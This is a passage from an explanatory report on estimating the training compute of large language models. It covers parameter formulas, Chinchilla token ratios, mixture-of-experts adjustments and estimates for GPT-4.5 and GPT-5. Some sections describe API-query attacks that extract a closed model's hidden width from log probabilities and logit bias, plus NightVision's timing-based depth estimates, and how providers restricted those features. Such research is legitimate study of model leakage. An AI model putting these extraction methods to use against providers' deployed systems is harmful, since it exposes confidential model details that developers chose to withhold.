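| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 2.4 billion | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

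For the dense models, the result is between 1% and 43% too low. The formula leaves out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back, and many newer models have larger feed-forward blocks than it assumes. Ellis and colleagues use a longer formula that corrects for both. It gives 8.0 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because they took the formula's default proportions from that model.

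Measuring a model's width doesn't reveal its number of layers, L. The model's last matrix produces the scores, and the rank of the table of scores is the same however many layers come before that matrix. For example, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B have the same width, but the Qwen model has more than twice as many layers and two and a half times as many parameters.

The formula is useless for estimating the total parameters of mixture-of-experts models, because a developer can add experts to every layer without changing the width or the number of layers. This is why the models of width 2,048 in the table range from 1.2 to 30.5 billion parameters.

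The compute rule uses active parameters, which vary much less, from 1.2 to 3.4 billion at that width. The four mixture-of-experts designs in the list have between 0.97 and 1.6 times as many active parameters as the formula gives. This is probably because developers tend to make experts small enough that the few each token uses add up to about one ordinary feed-forward block. But a model that sent each token to twice as many experts of the same size could have nearly twice the active parameters at the same width and depth. Four designs with at most 30.5 billion parameters each are also weak evidence about the largest closed models.

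Finlayson and colleagues point out that if gpt-3.5-turbo was a mixture-of-experts model, it could have had far more than 7 billion parameters in total. Their 7 billion estimate would then be compatible with the 20 billion reported in the withdrawn Microsoft paper. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

Measuring the width repeatedly could also show when a developer has replaced a model. If the width changes between two versions sold under the same name, the developer has almost certainly trained a new base model, whose training compute needs a separate estimate. An unchanged width would be only weak evidence that the base model is the same, because developers often reuse the same dimensions in new models.

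### How API access changed

Both teams relied on two API features. One returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and the other, called logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two, the researchers could work out a model's score for every token in its vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A customer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that logit bias still changed which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the log probabilities the API returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the method had never worked on its models.

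These changes made measuring a model's width more expensive, but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much when a customer can't use the two features together.

Google has more recently gone further by withdrawing log probabilities for its Gemini 3 series. It had introduced them for Gemini models on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In the forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer wrote that the feature had worked until the day of the post. On the same forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended.

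GPT-6 Astra has never supported log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove them from requests unless reasoning is off. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models. OpenAI gave no reason in these notices, so these restrictions may have nothing to do with hiding the models' dimensions.

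A developer could also leave the numbers available but make them misleading. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding nearly inactive dimensions to GPT-2 Small's last matrix could make the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768, without noticeably changing its answers. A clean measurement of a closed model is therefore good evidence of its width only if the developer hasn't disguised it.

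### NightVision

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method for APIs that return only the log probability of the token the model produces. It still uses the rank of a table of scores, but each response fills in only one entry, so the researchers have to collect responses until many prompts have produced the same set of tokens. The number of tokens in that set must exceed the model's width.

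Researchers used models' responses to estimate the width of 32 open-weight models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimates were wrong by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but wrong by 49% to 64% for some dense models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was well below the true width of 4,096 even with the largest number of responses the researchers collected.

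To estimate depth, NightVision uses the time a model takes to process long prompts, which grows roughly in proportion to

layers × width × (prompt length)²

Once a model's width is known, its depth (the number of layers) can be estimated from response times, and its parameter count from the width and depth together. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were up to about 53% when the exact width was used. When the width of larger models was also estimated, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth error was lower despite the inexact width, perhaps because the averages cover different models. An estimate that is 65% too low is about a third of the true size.

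The timing results may not carry over to commercial services. Ellis and colleagues sent one request at a time to models running on hardware they controlled, and compared the times with those of models whose dimensions they knew. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving conditions. Response times also depend on architecture. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models replace some attention layers with a kind that requires less computation, so the relationship between their dimensions and response times is different.

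NightVision is also very expensive. A typical measurement took about 400 billion tokens, which at OpenAI's standard input prices would cost about $40,000 for GPT-6 Luna and $800,000 for GPT-6 Sol. Estimating a model's width to within 30% of the true value cost 12 to 190 times as much as with the 2024 method. The largest tests needed 20 billion responses from a single model, which would take more than seven months at 1,000 responses a second. All the models tested had widths of 4,096 or less, and wider models would need more responses.

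### What a width would add to a compute estimate

NightVision can't measure the width of GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models, because their APIs return no log probabilities. The 2024 method can work without log probabilities, at a higher cost, but only where customers can still use logit bias. Even with logit bias, it would probably fail on Astra, which always reasons before it answers, so the same prompt can produce different scores each time. Outsiders can still time responses, but even on known hardware this would give only the product of layers and width. The parameter formula multiplies that product by the width again, so the width would still be needed. Unless the 2024 method still works on some of these models, API outputs add almost nothing to a compute estimate for them.

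An exact width, if someone could get it, would help in estimating training compute. Suppose a closed model had a width of 8,192 and probably between 60 and 120 layers. The formula would give 48 to 97 billion active parameters. If the true number could be up to 1.6 times the formula's result, as in the small mixture-of-experts models, the upper end would be about 155 billion. Training would then take between 2.9 × 10²³ and 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens.

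That range spans a factor of about three, compared with six for the estimate from Claude Opus 5.5's price and 37 for the one from GPT-5.5's recall. But the formula squares the width, so if the width could be 23% too high or too low, which is NightVision's average error, the range would widen to a factor of about eight. A width that uncertain would narrow the estimate no more than the price does, and it would cost far more to obtain.

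## How is the number of training tokens estimated?

Price, speed, recall and architecture are clues to a model's size, but they reveal little about how much text the developer trained it on. Two models of the same design cost the same to run even if one was trained on ten times as many tokens. Without a leak, an estimator has to assume a token count. The usual assumption is 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, but most recent open-weight models were trained on far more tokens per parameter.

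### Where the ratio comes from

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between model size and training data. With the same compute, doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. A model that is too large is trained on too little text, and one that is too small can't make full use of its training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at each level of compute.

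"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best model size and token count for a given amount of compute. One was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and check which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of many sizes with each one. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the best size was where the loss was lowest. Both methods found that the best size and the best token count each grow roughly with the square root of compute, so the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes.

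The remaining method was to fit a formula to all the results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. A budget is best divided when shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer lowers the loss.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times larger. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

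The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is rounded. In the paper's table, the recommended number of training tokens is 20.2 billion for a 1-billion-parameter model and 21.2 trillion for a 1-trillion-parameter model. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the table lists 3.7 trillion tokens, but the text gives 4.2 trillion, or 24 per parameter.

### What Epoch's replication corrected

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave different results from their other two methods. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20. For Gopher's compute budget, the original coefficients give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The new ones give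 about 72 billion and 1.3 trillion, which almost exactly match Chinchilla's parameter and token counts.

Hoffmann and colleagues made two mistakes. Their fitting software stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. They also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably worsened the formula's predictions. Correcting these mistakes did not change the ratio of 20 and strengthened the evidence for it.

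The replication weakened the original claim to precision. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as compute to the power 1 − 2a. Hoffmann and colleagues used this method to put a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted 115 points from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper by a different technique and got a similarly wide interval, centred on 0.50.

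This uncertainty grows as a model's compute moves further beyond the range of the experiments. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 900 times Chinchilla's compute. Within two standard errors of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, a could be as low as 0.48 or as high as 0.55. At Grok 4's compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise to about 26 if a were 0.48, or fall to about 10 if a were 0.55.

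The best ratio also depends on the data. *on ai scaling*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, reports an optimum of 37 tokens per parameter at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Meta's Llama 3 experiments. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the Chinchilla ratio, but by its own measurements it barely overtrained the model.

### From size to compute, and back

With D = 20 × N, the compute rule becomes

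training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

and an estimator who knows the compute but not the size can turn it round:

N ≈ √(compute ÷ 120)

For example, at 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 gives about 420 billion active parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens. The leaked figures are 280 billion and 13 trillion, so if the leak is right, both estimates are fairly close, each off by a factor of about 1.5.

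Going from size to compute is riskier. The table shows the result for a model with 200 billion active parameters under four assumptions about its data:

| Assumption | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 120 tokens per parameter | 24 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
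| 400 tokens per parameter | 80 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, although the size is the same in every row.

Using a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters also magnifies errors in the size estimate. Doubling the parameter estimate doubles the token estimate too, which quadruples the compute estimate. If GPT-4o is dense, applying the Chinchilla ratio to Erdil's range of 100 to 400 billion parameters gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 16-fold range. Assuming 15 trillion tokens regardless of size gives 9 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fourfold range.

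If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a model's size can be estimated from the square root of its training compute, so a compute estimate that is four times too high makes the size estimate only twice too high. But using the wrong ratio can still cause a large error. At 20 tokens per parameter, Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would imply 158 billion active parameters, almost five times the true number.

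### The ratio in models with known data

The next table applies the Chinchilla ratio to models whose developers disclosed both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The figures for the three newest DeepSeek models come from the company's reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute from 120 × N² | Compute from disclosed figures |
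|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 475 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
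| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2,810 | 3.1 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The Chinchilla estimate is too low for every model, by a factor of 1.9 for Llama 3.1 405B, 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 140 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. By then, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, and another year of growth at the same rate would bring them to about 1,200 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio is well below that, and both Flash models' ratios are well above it.

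Applying the trend to a large closed model would be a mistake. At 1,200 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion active parameters would have been trained on 600 trillion tokens, 13 times the largest token count in the table. The ratio rose partly because developers of open-weight models cut the number of active parameters, and developers of closed models may not have done the same.

Some published ratios are also not evidence. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, the data table behind its trend, lists a ratio of 235 for Mistral Large 2. But Mistral never disclosed a token count, and the table's figure of 29 trillion tokens matches what Epoch AI's compute estimate would imply. The token count for Grok-1, an early xAI model, has a confidence rating of only "speculative". Choosing a ratio from such entries and then using it to estimate compute would be circular.

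Some sources also divide tokens by total parameters rather than active ones. For DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from Databricks, the personal website *synthetic pretraining tracker* gives 91 tokens per total parameter, while Epoch AI gives 333 per active parameter. Smaller differences come from which parameters developers count. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, excludes from its count the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

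Some mixture-of-experts models come close to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter when all their parameters are counted, but this is probably a coincidence. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per total parameter, Kimi K2 about 15 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 21. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 113, because DeepSeek trained it on nearly the same amount of text as the Pro model, which has almost six times as many total parameters.

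### Why developers go past the Chinchilla ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model that a given amount of training compute could produce, without counting the cost of running it. Erdil argues that demand for AI services rose so sharply after GPT-4 that this cost became a large part of what developers spend on a model. A smaller model trained on more tokens can match a larger one and be cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

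Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula, a developer who wanted to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size would have to train 35 billion parameters on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but the smaller model would use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations for each token it processed for customers. It would save compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular service can do quickly.

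Overtraining does a model little harm, so developers can choose from a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios, which makes their choice hard to guess. By a rule of thumb in *on ai scaling*, using ten times the best ratio is about as bad as having half the training compute, and using 30 times is about as bad as having a third. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a smaller penalty for tenfold overtraining, equivalent to dividing the compute by about 1.6.

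Reasoning models give developers another reason to keep models small. If a model generates ten hidden tokens for each token the customer sees, savings on every token matter more.

Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, also lets developers use smaller models. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. Meta openly used distillation for Llama 3.2 1B. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that Meta trained this 1.23-billion-parameter model on up to 9 trillion tokens, or 7,300 per parameter, using the predictions of its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models as targets.

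The compute rule leaves out the larger models' computation. For Llama 3.2 1B, it gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. If both larger models processed all 9 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, they used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 times as much. Whether to count this in the small model's training compute is a matter of definition, and estimators should state which definition they use.

### Adjusting the ratio for sparse models

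In a mixture-of-experts model, a high ratio of training tokens to active parameters may be the best use of training compute rather than a way to save on running costs. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with different shares of inactive experts. For a fixed amount of compute, the best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens.

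For a fixed amount of training compute, a model with fewer active parameters can be trained on more tokens. If the optimal number of active parameters halves, the number of tokens doubles, so the number of tokens per active parameter quadruples.

According to *on ai scaling*, Abnar and colleagues' results imply that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is three times as high as for a dense model when a model uses one expert in eight, and six times as high when it uses one in 32. If the dense ratio is about 40, which is Meta's optimum, rounded, these ratios are 120 and 240. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI hardware and model sizes, uses the same adjustment. At 120 tokens per parameter, the compute rule becomes 720 × N².

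The multipliers are rough, because they come from much smaller training runs than the ones an estimator wants to apply them to. A separate study does point the same way. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained mixture-of-experts models at Amazon with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and also found that the best number of active parameters falls as models become sparser. Solving their fitted formula for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with experts a quarter of the usual width, gives the following ratios:

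| Share of parameters inactive | Best tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 60 |
| 87.5% | about 150 |
| 97% | about 330 |

These figures are somewhat higher than 120 and 240, but close enough to suggest that the adjustment is about the right size. The figures are approximate because the data don't determine every coefficient in the formula separately. The two studies also define sparsity differently, with Abnar and colleagues counting inactive experts and Sarkar and colleagues counting inactive parameters.

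Sarkar and colleagues found no point at which greater sparsity stopped helping when they counted only arithmetic, but they did find one when they included the time chips spend exchanging data. A developer's best ratio therefore depends partly on its hardware, which outsiders often don't know.

With the adjustment, recent open-weight models are much closer to the optimum. Kimi K2's ratio is about twice the adjusted optimum of 240, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is nearly three times it. Without the adjustment, their ratios are 24 and 34 times the optimum. But the adjustment overestimates GPT-4's training tokens. With two of 16 experts in use, the adjusted ratio would be 120, which implies 34 trillion tokens, more than twice the leaked number.

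### Borrowing a token count

Developers tend to train models of different sizes on similar amounts of text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so the ratio ranged from about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 39 for the largest. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for both its 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. It is therefore usually safer to assume that a model was trained on the same number of tokens as comparable models than to assume the same number of tokens per parameter.

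Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If someone had assumed the same number for eleven open-weight models in Epoch AI's table released between then and July 2025, from Qwen2-72B to EXAONE 4.0 32B, the estimate would have been within a factor of two for eight of them and too high by at most 2.3 times for the other three. Estimates from the Chinchilla ratio would have been within a factor of two for only two of the eleven, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B, and too low for the others by factors of about 5 to 28.

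A token count borrowed from other models needs regular updating. Alibaba's Qwen3 models used 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and DeepSeek's 2026 models used 32 to 45 trillion. The count can also differ between versions of the same model. Thompson (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 at 30.5 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as the original Kimi K2, though the two have about the same number of active parameters.

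The method also depends on closed developers using about as much text as open ones, and GPT-4 may be a counterexample. An estimate borrowed from the largest token count known at its release would have been 1.4 trillion, about a ninth of the leaked figure of 13 trillion. Applying the Chinchilla ratio to 280 billion active parameters gives 5.6 trillion, which is much closer. A developer with far more compute than its competitors may well use more data too, so a count borrowed from open-weight models could be too low for the leading closed ones.

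Estimators often combine several methods. Thompson starts from an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters and adjusts the result to fit what a developer has disclosed about its compute, hardware, training time and data. This is reasonable, but a token count derived from a parameter estimate isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

Different methods can give very different estimates for the same model. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters, Thompson lists 30 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 chip-hours of training. At 40% of the chips' top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 100 trillion tokens, or 200 trillion with 8-bit arithmetic. Thompson's figure would fit the reported hours if the chips reached only 12% of their top 16-bit speed. That is low, but a model with so few active parameters may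 be hard to train efficiently, and post-training may have used some of the hours.

### How much data there is, and what counts as a token

The supply of usable data sets a loose upper limit on the number of training tokens. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they have, but 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, is a plausible working assumption. The limit matters most for large models. Based on its price, Claude Opus 5.5 could have up to 1.5 trillion active parameters. At 400 tokens per parameter, it would need 600 trillion tokens, three times the assumed supply. At 120 tokens per parameter, it would need 180 trillion, slightly less than the assumed supply.

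The size of a dataset can underestimate or overestimate the number of training tokens, because developers may repeat data or use only part of it. Epoch AI's table has examples of both. The developers of CodeT5+, a model for computer code, trained it on 51.5 billion tokens about 11 times over, for a total of roughly 560 billion. The developers of Skywork-13B had a dataset of 6 trillion tokens but used only 3.2 trillion.

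Repeating data brings diminishing returns. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that sparse mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than dense models do. Its largest models had only 1 billion active parameters, so the effect may differ in much larger ones. If the effect holds there, a developer short of data has a reason to use a less sparse model and fewer tokens per parameter.

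Synthetic data, which a model generates, can extend the supply without exact repetition. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, describes a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens, apparently Kimi K2's, in which a language model rephrased texts on knowledge and mathematics. Rephrasing the texts worked better than repeating them. The compute rule counts synthetic tokens like any others but leaves out the compute used to generate them. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* still lists the synthetic share as undisclosed or to be determined for many open-weight models, so an estimate based on even a disclosed token count may omit substantial compute.

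The number of tokens in an image depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion training tokens include both text and images. A separate encoder first divides each image into a grid of features, and the model then merges each three-by-three block into one token, so an image produces one-ninth as many tokens as it would without merging. The number of tokens in a second of audio also depends on the encoder. A multimodal model's token count is therefore hard to compare with a text-only model's, and it does not account for the compute used by the image or audio encoder.

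The same model also uses 8 billion active parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. The larger number is probably right for training, where the model has to predict every token. Using the smaller one would halve the compute estimate.

### When the Chinchilla ratio is still defensible

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter works best for large dense models from the two years after Hoffmann and colleagues published it. Meta's LLaMA-65B had 22 tokens per parameter, Falcon-180B had 19 and Llama 2 70B had 29. As late as June 2024, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 26 tokens per parameter. For older models, the ratio overestimates the number of tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one to two tokens per parameter, and applying the ratio to GPT-3 would make its training compute about 12 times too high.

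For a closed model released since 2024, 20 tokens per active parameter is better treated as a lower limit than as a best guess. Unless it was short of data, a developer would have little reason to use fewer, because it would probably get a worse model for its compute, and one that cost more to run. A compute estimate that assumes 20 tokens per parameter is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. When model size is instead estimated from compute, the same assumption tends to make the size estimate too high.

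For a sparse 2026 model with 200 billion active parameters, the alternatives roughly agree. Assuming the same number of training tokens as DeepSeek, 32 to 45 trillion, gives 3.8 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the adjusted ratios of 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter give 2.9 to 5.8 × 10²⁵. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, they disagree. DeepSeek's token counts give 1.9 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the adjusted ratios give 7.2 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ and require 120 to 240 trillion tokens. No open-weight model in these comparisons has more than 405 billion active parameters, so disclosed data can't show which estimate is closer for the largest closed models.

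## How are recent frontier models estimated when almost nothing is disclosed?

For the largest recent models, no size or token count is reliable enough to use directly in the compute rule. Trackers instead use whatever evidence they can find, such as satellite pictures of a data centre, a remark about cost, or a set of benchmark scores. Different kinds of evidence can give very different estimates, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

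### GPT-4.5 from its chips

In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI worked from the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 because it knew more about the chips than about the number of operations they performed. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days (both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles). It based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

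Epoch AI used these inputs to calculate a cost, but they give a compute figure too. An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the low and high inputs give

40,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (165 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Assuming 30% utilisation at the low end and 50% at the high end widens the range to 9.2 × 10²⁵ to 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the estimate would reach either end only if all three inputs were off in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, and 30–50% is also an 80% range, the 80% range for compute is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of 2.6 × 10²⁶.

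However, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a quarter of the middle value and below the lowest estimate from the hardware inputs. If OpenAI used 40,000 H100s for 90 days, this figure implies that they ran at 21% of their top speed.

The lower figure is based on GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, a method that underestimates compute for models that perform badly for the amount used. GPT-4.5 may well have been such a model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The hardware estimate is therefore more plausible, provided OpenAI did use the Goodyear cluster for this run. Epoch AI counts xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, but by the hardware estimate GPT-4.5, released the same month, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP too.

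### GPT-5 from guesses about the model

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Epoch AI based its estimate on guesses about the model's size and number of pretraining tokens, rather than on the chips used. It then added 10% to 200% of the pretraining compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own answers. Its median estimate was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it thought the total was probably under 10²⁶ FLOP.

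Some round numbers, which are illustrations and not Epoch AI's own inputs, show how the sum works. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning brings the total to:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total with 100 billion active parameters | Total with 200 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
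| 67% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 200% | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

A twentyfold range in the estimate of reinforcement learning compute changes the total by less than a factor of three, because every case includes the same pretraining compute. Doubling the guessed model size doubles the whole estimate, and would make the total about as likely to be above 10²⁶ FLOP as below it, rather than probably below.

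Epoch AI's spending analysis gave GPT-4o an 80% range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which allows a rough check. Vladimir Nesov thinks OpenAI probably built both its o3 reasoning model and GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's pretraining. If GPT-5 shares that base, adding 10% to 200% gives a total between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's median is well within that range. But GPT-4o's compute is also an estimate, so this shows only that the estimates are consistent with each other.

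Epoch AI argues that better post-training allowed OpenAI to train a new flagship on less compute than the model before it. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough figure based on limited data, and that it varies between benchmarks.

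OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the practice problems and the spare compute for experiments, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were expecting a GPT-5. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help much in estimating the compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 to 100% by May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out. If it grew tenfold every eight months instead, it would have reached only about 25% by GPT-5's release.

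Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5. That conclusion is safe using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, but not using the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's own list, because the median estimate for GPT-5 is only a fifth lower and its uncertainty is much larger than that difference.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the count

The 6 × N × D rule assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model has to write it first. It generates several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more, so if the developer uses every answer

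reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × N × tokens generated

Developers may discard many of the answers a model generates for training. If the model learns from only one in four, each token it learns from takes 14 FLOP per active parameter, of which 8 go to generating that token and three discarded ones, and 6 go to learning from it. Applying the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter to each token the model learned from would then miss more than half of the compute. Using a second model to grade the answers would take additional compute.

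For the illustrative model with 100 billion active parameters, spending 10% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining means generating 3.75 trillion tokens. At 200%, it means generating 75 trillion tokens, which is 50% more than in the model's pretraining data and equivalent to 7.5 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. The top of Epoch AI's range therefore seems high for a model from mid-2025, though not impossible.

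Estimates from hardware tend to be too high. During reinforcement learning, memory speed limits how fast chips generate answers, so their utilisation may be only a quarter to a third of what it is in pretraining. If a developer split its chip time equally between the two, reinforcement learning would then add only 25% to 33% to the pretraining FLOP count, not the 100% that equal utilisation would imply.

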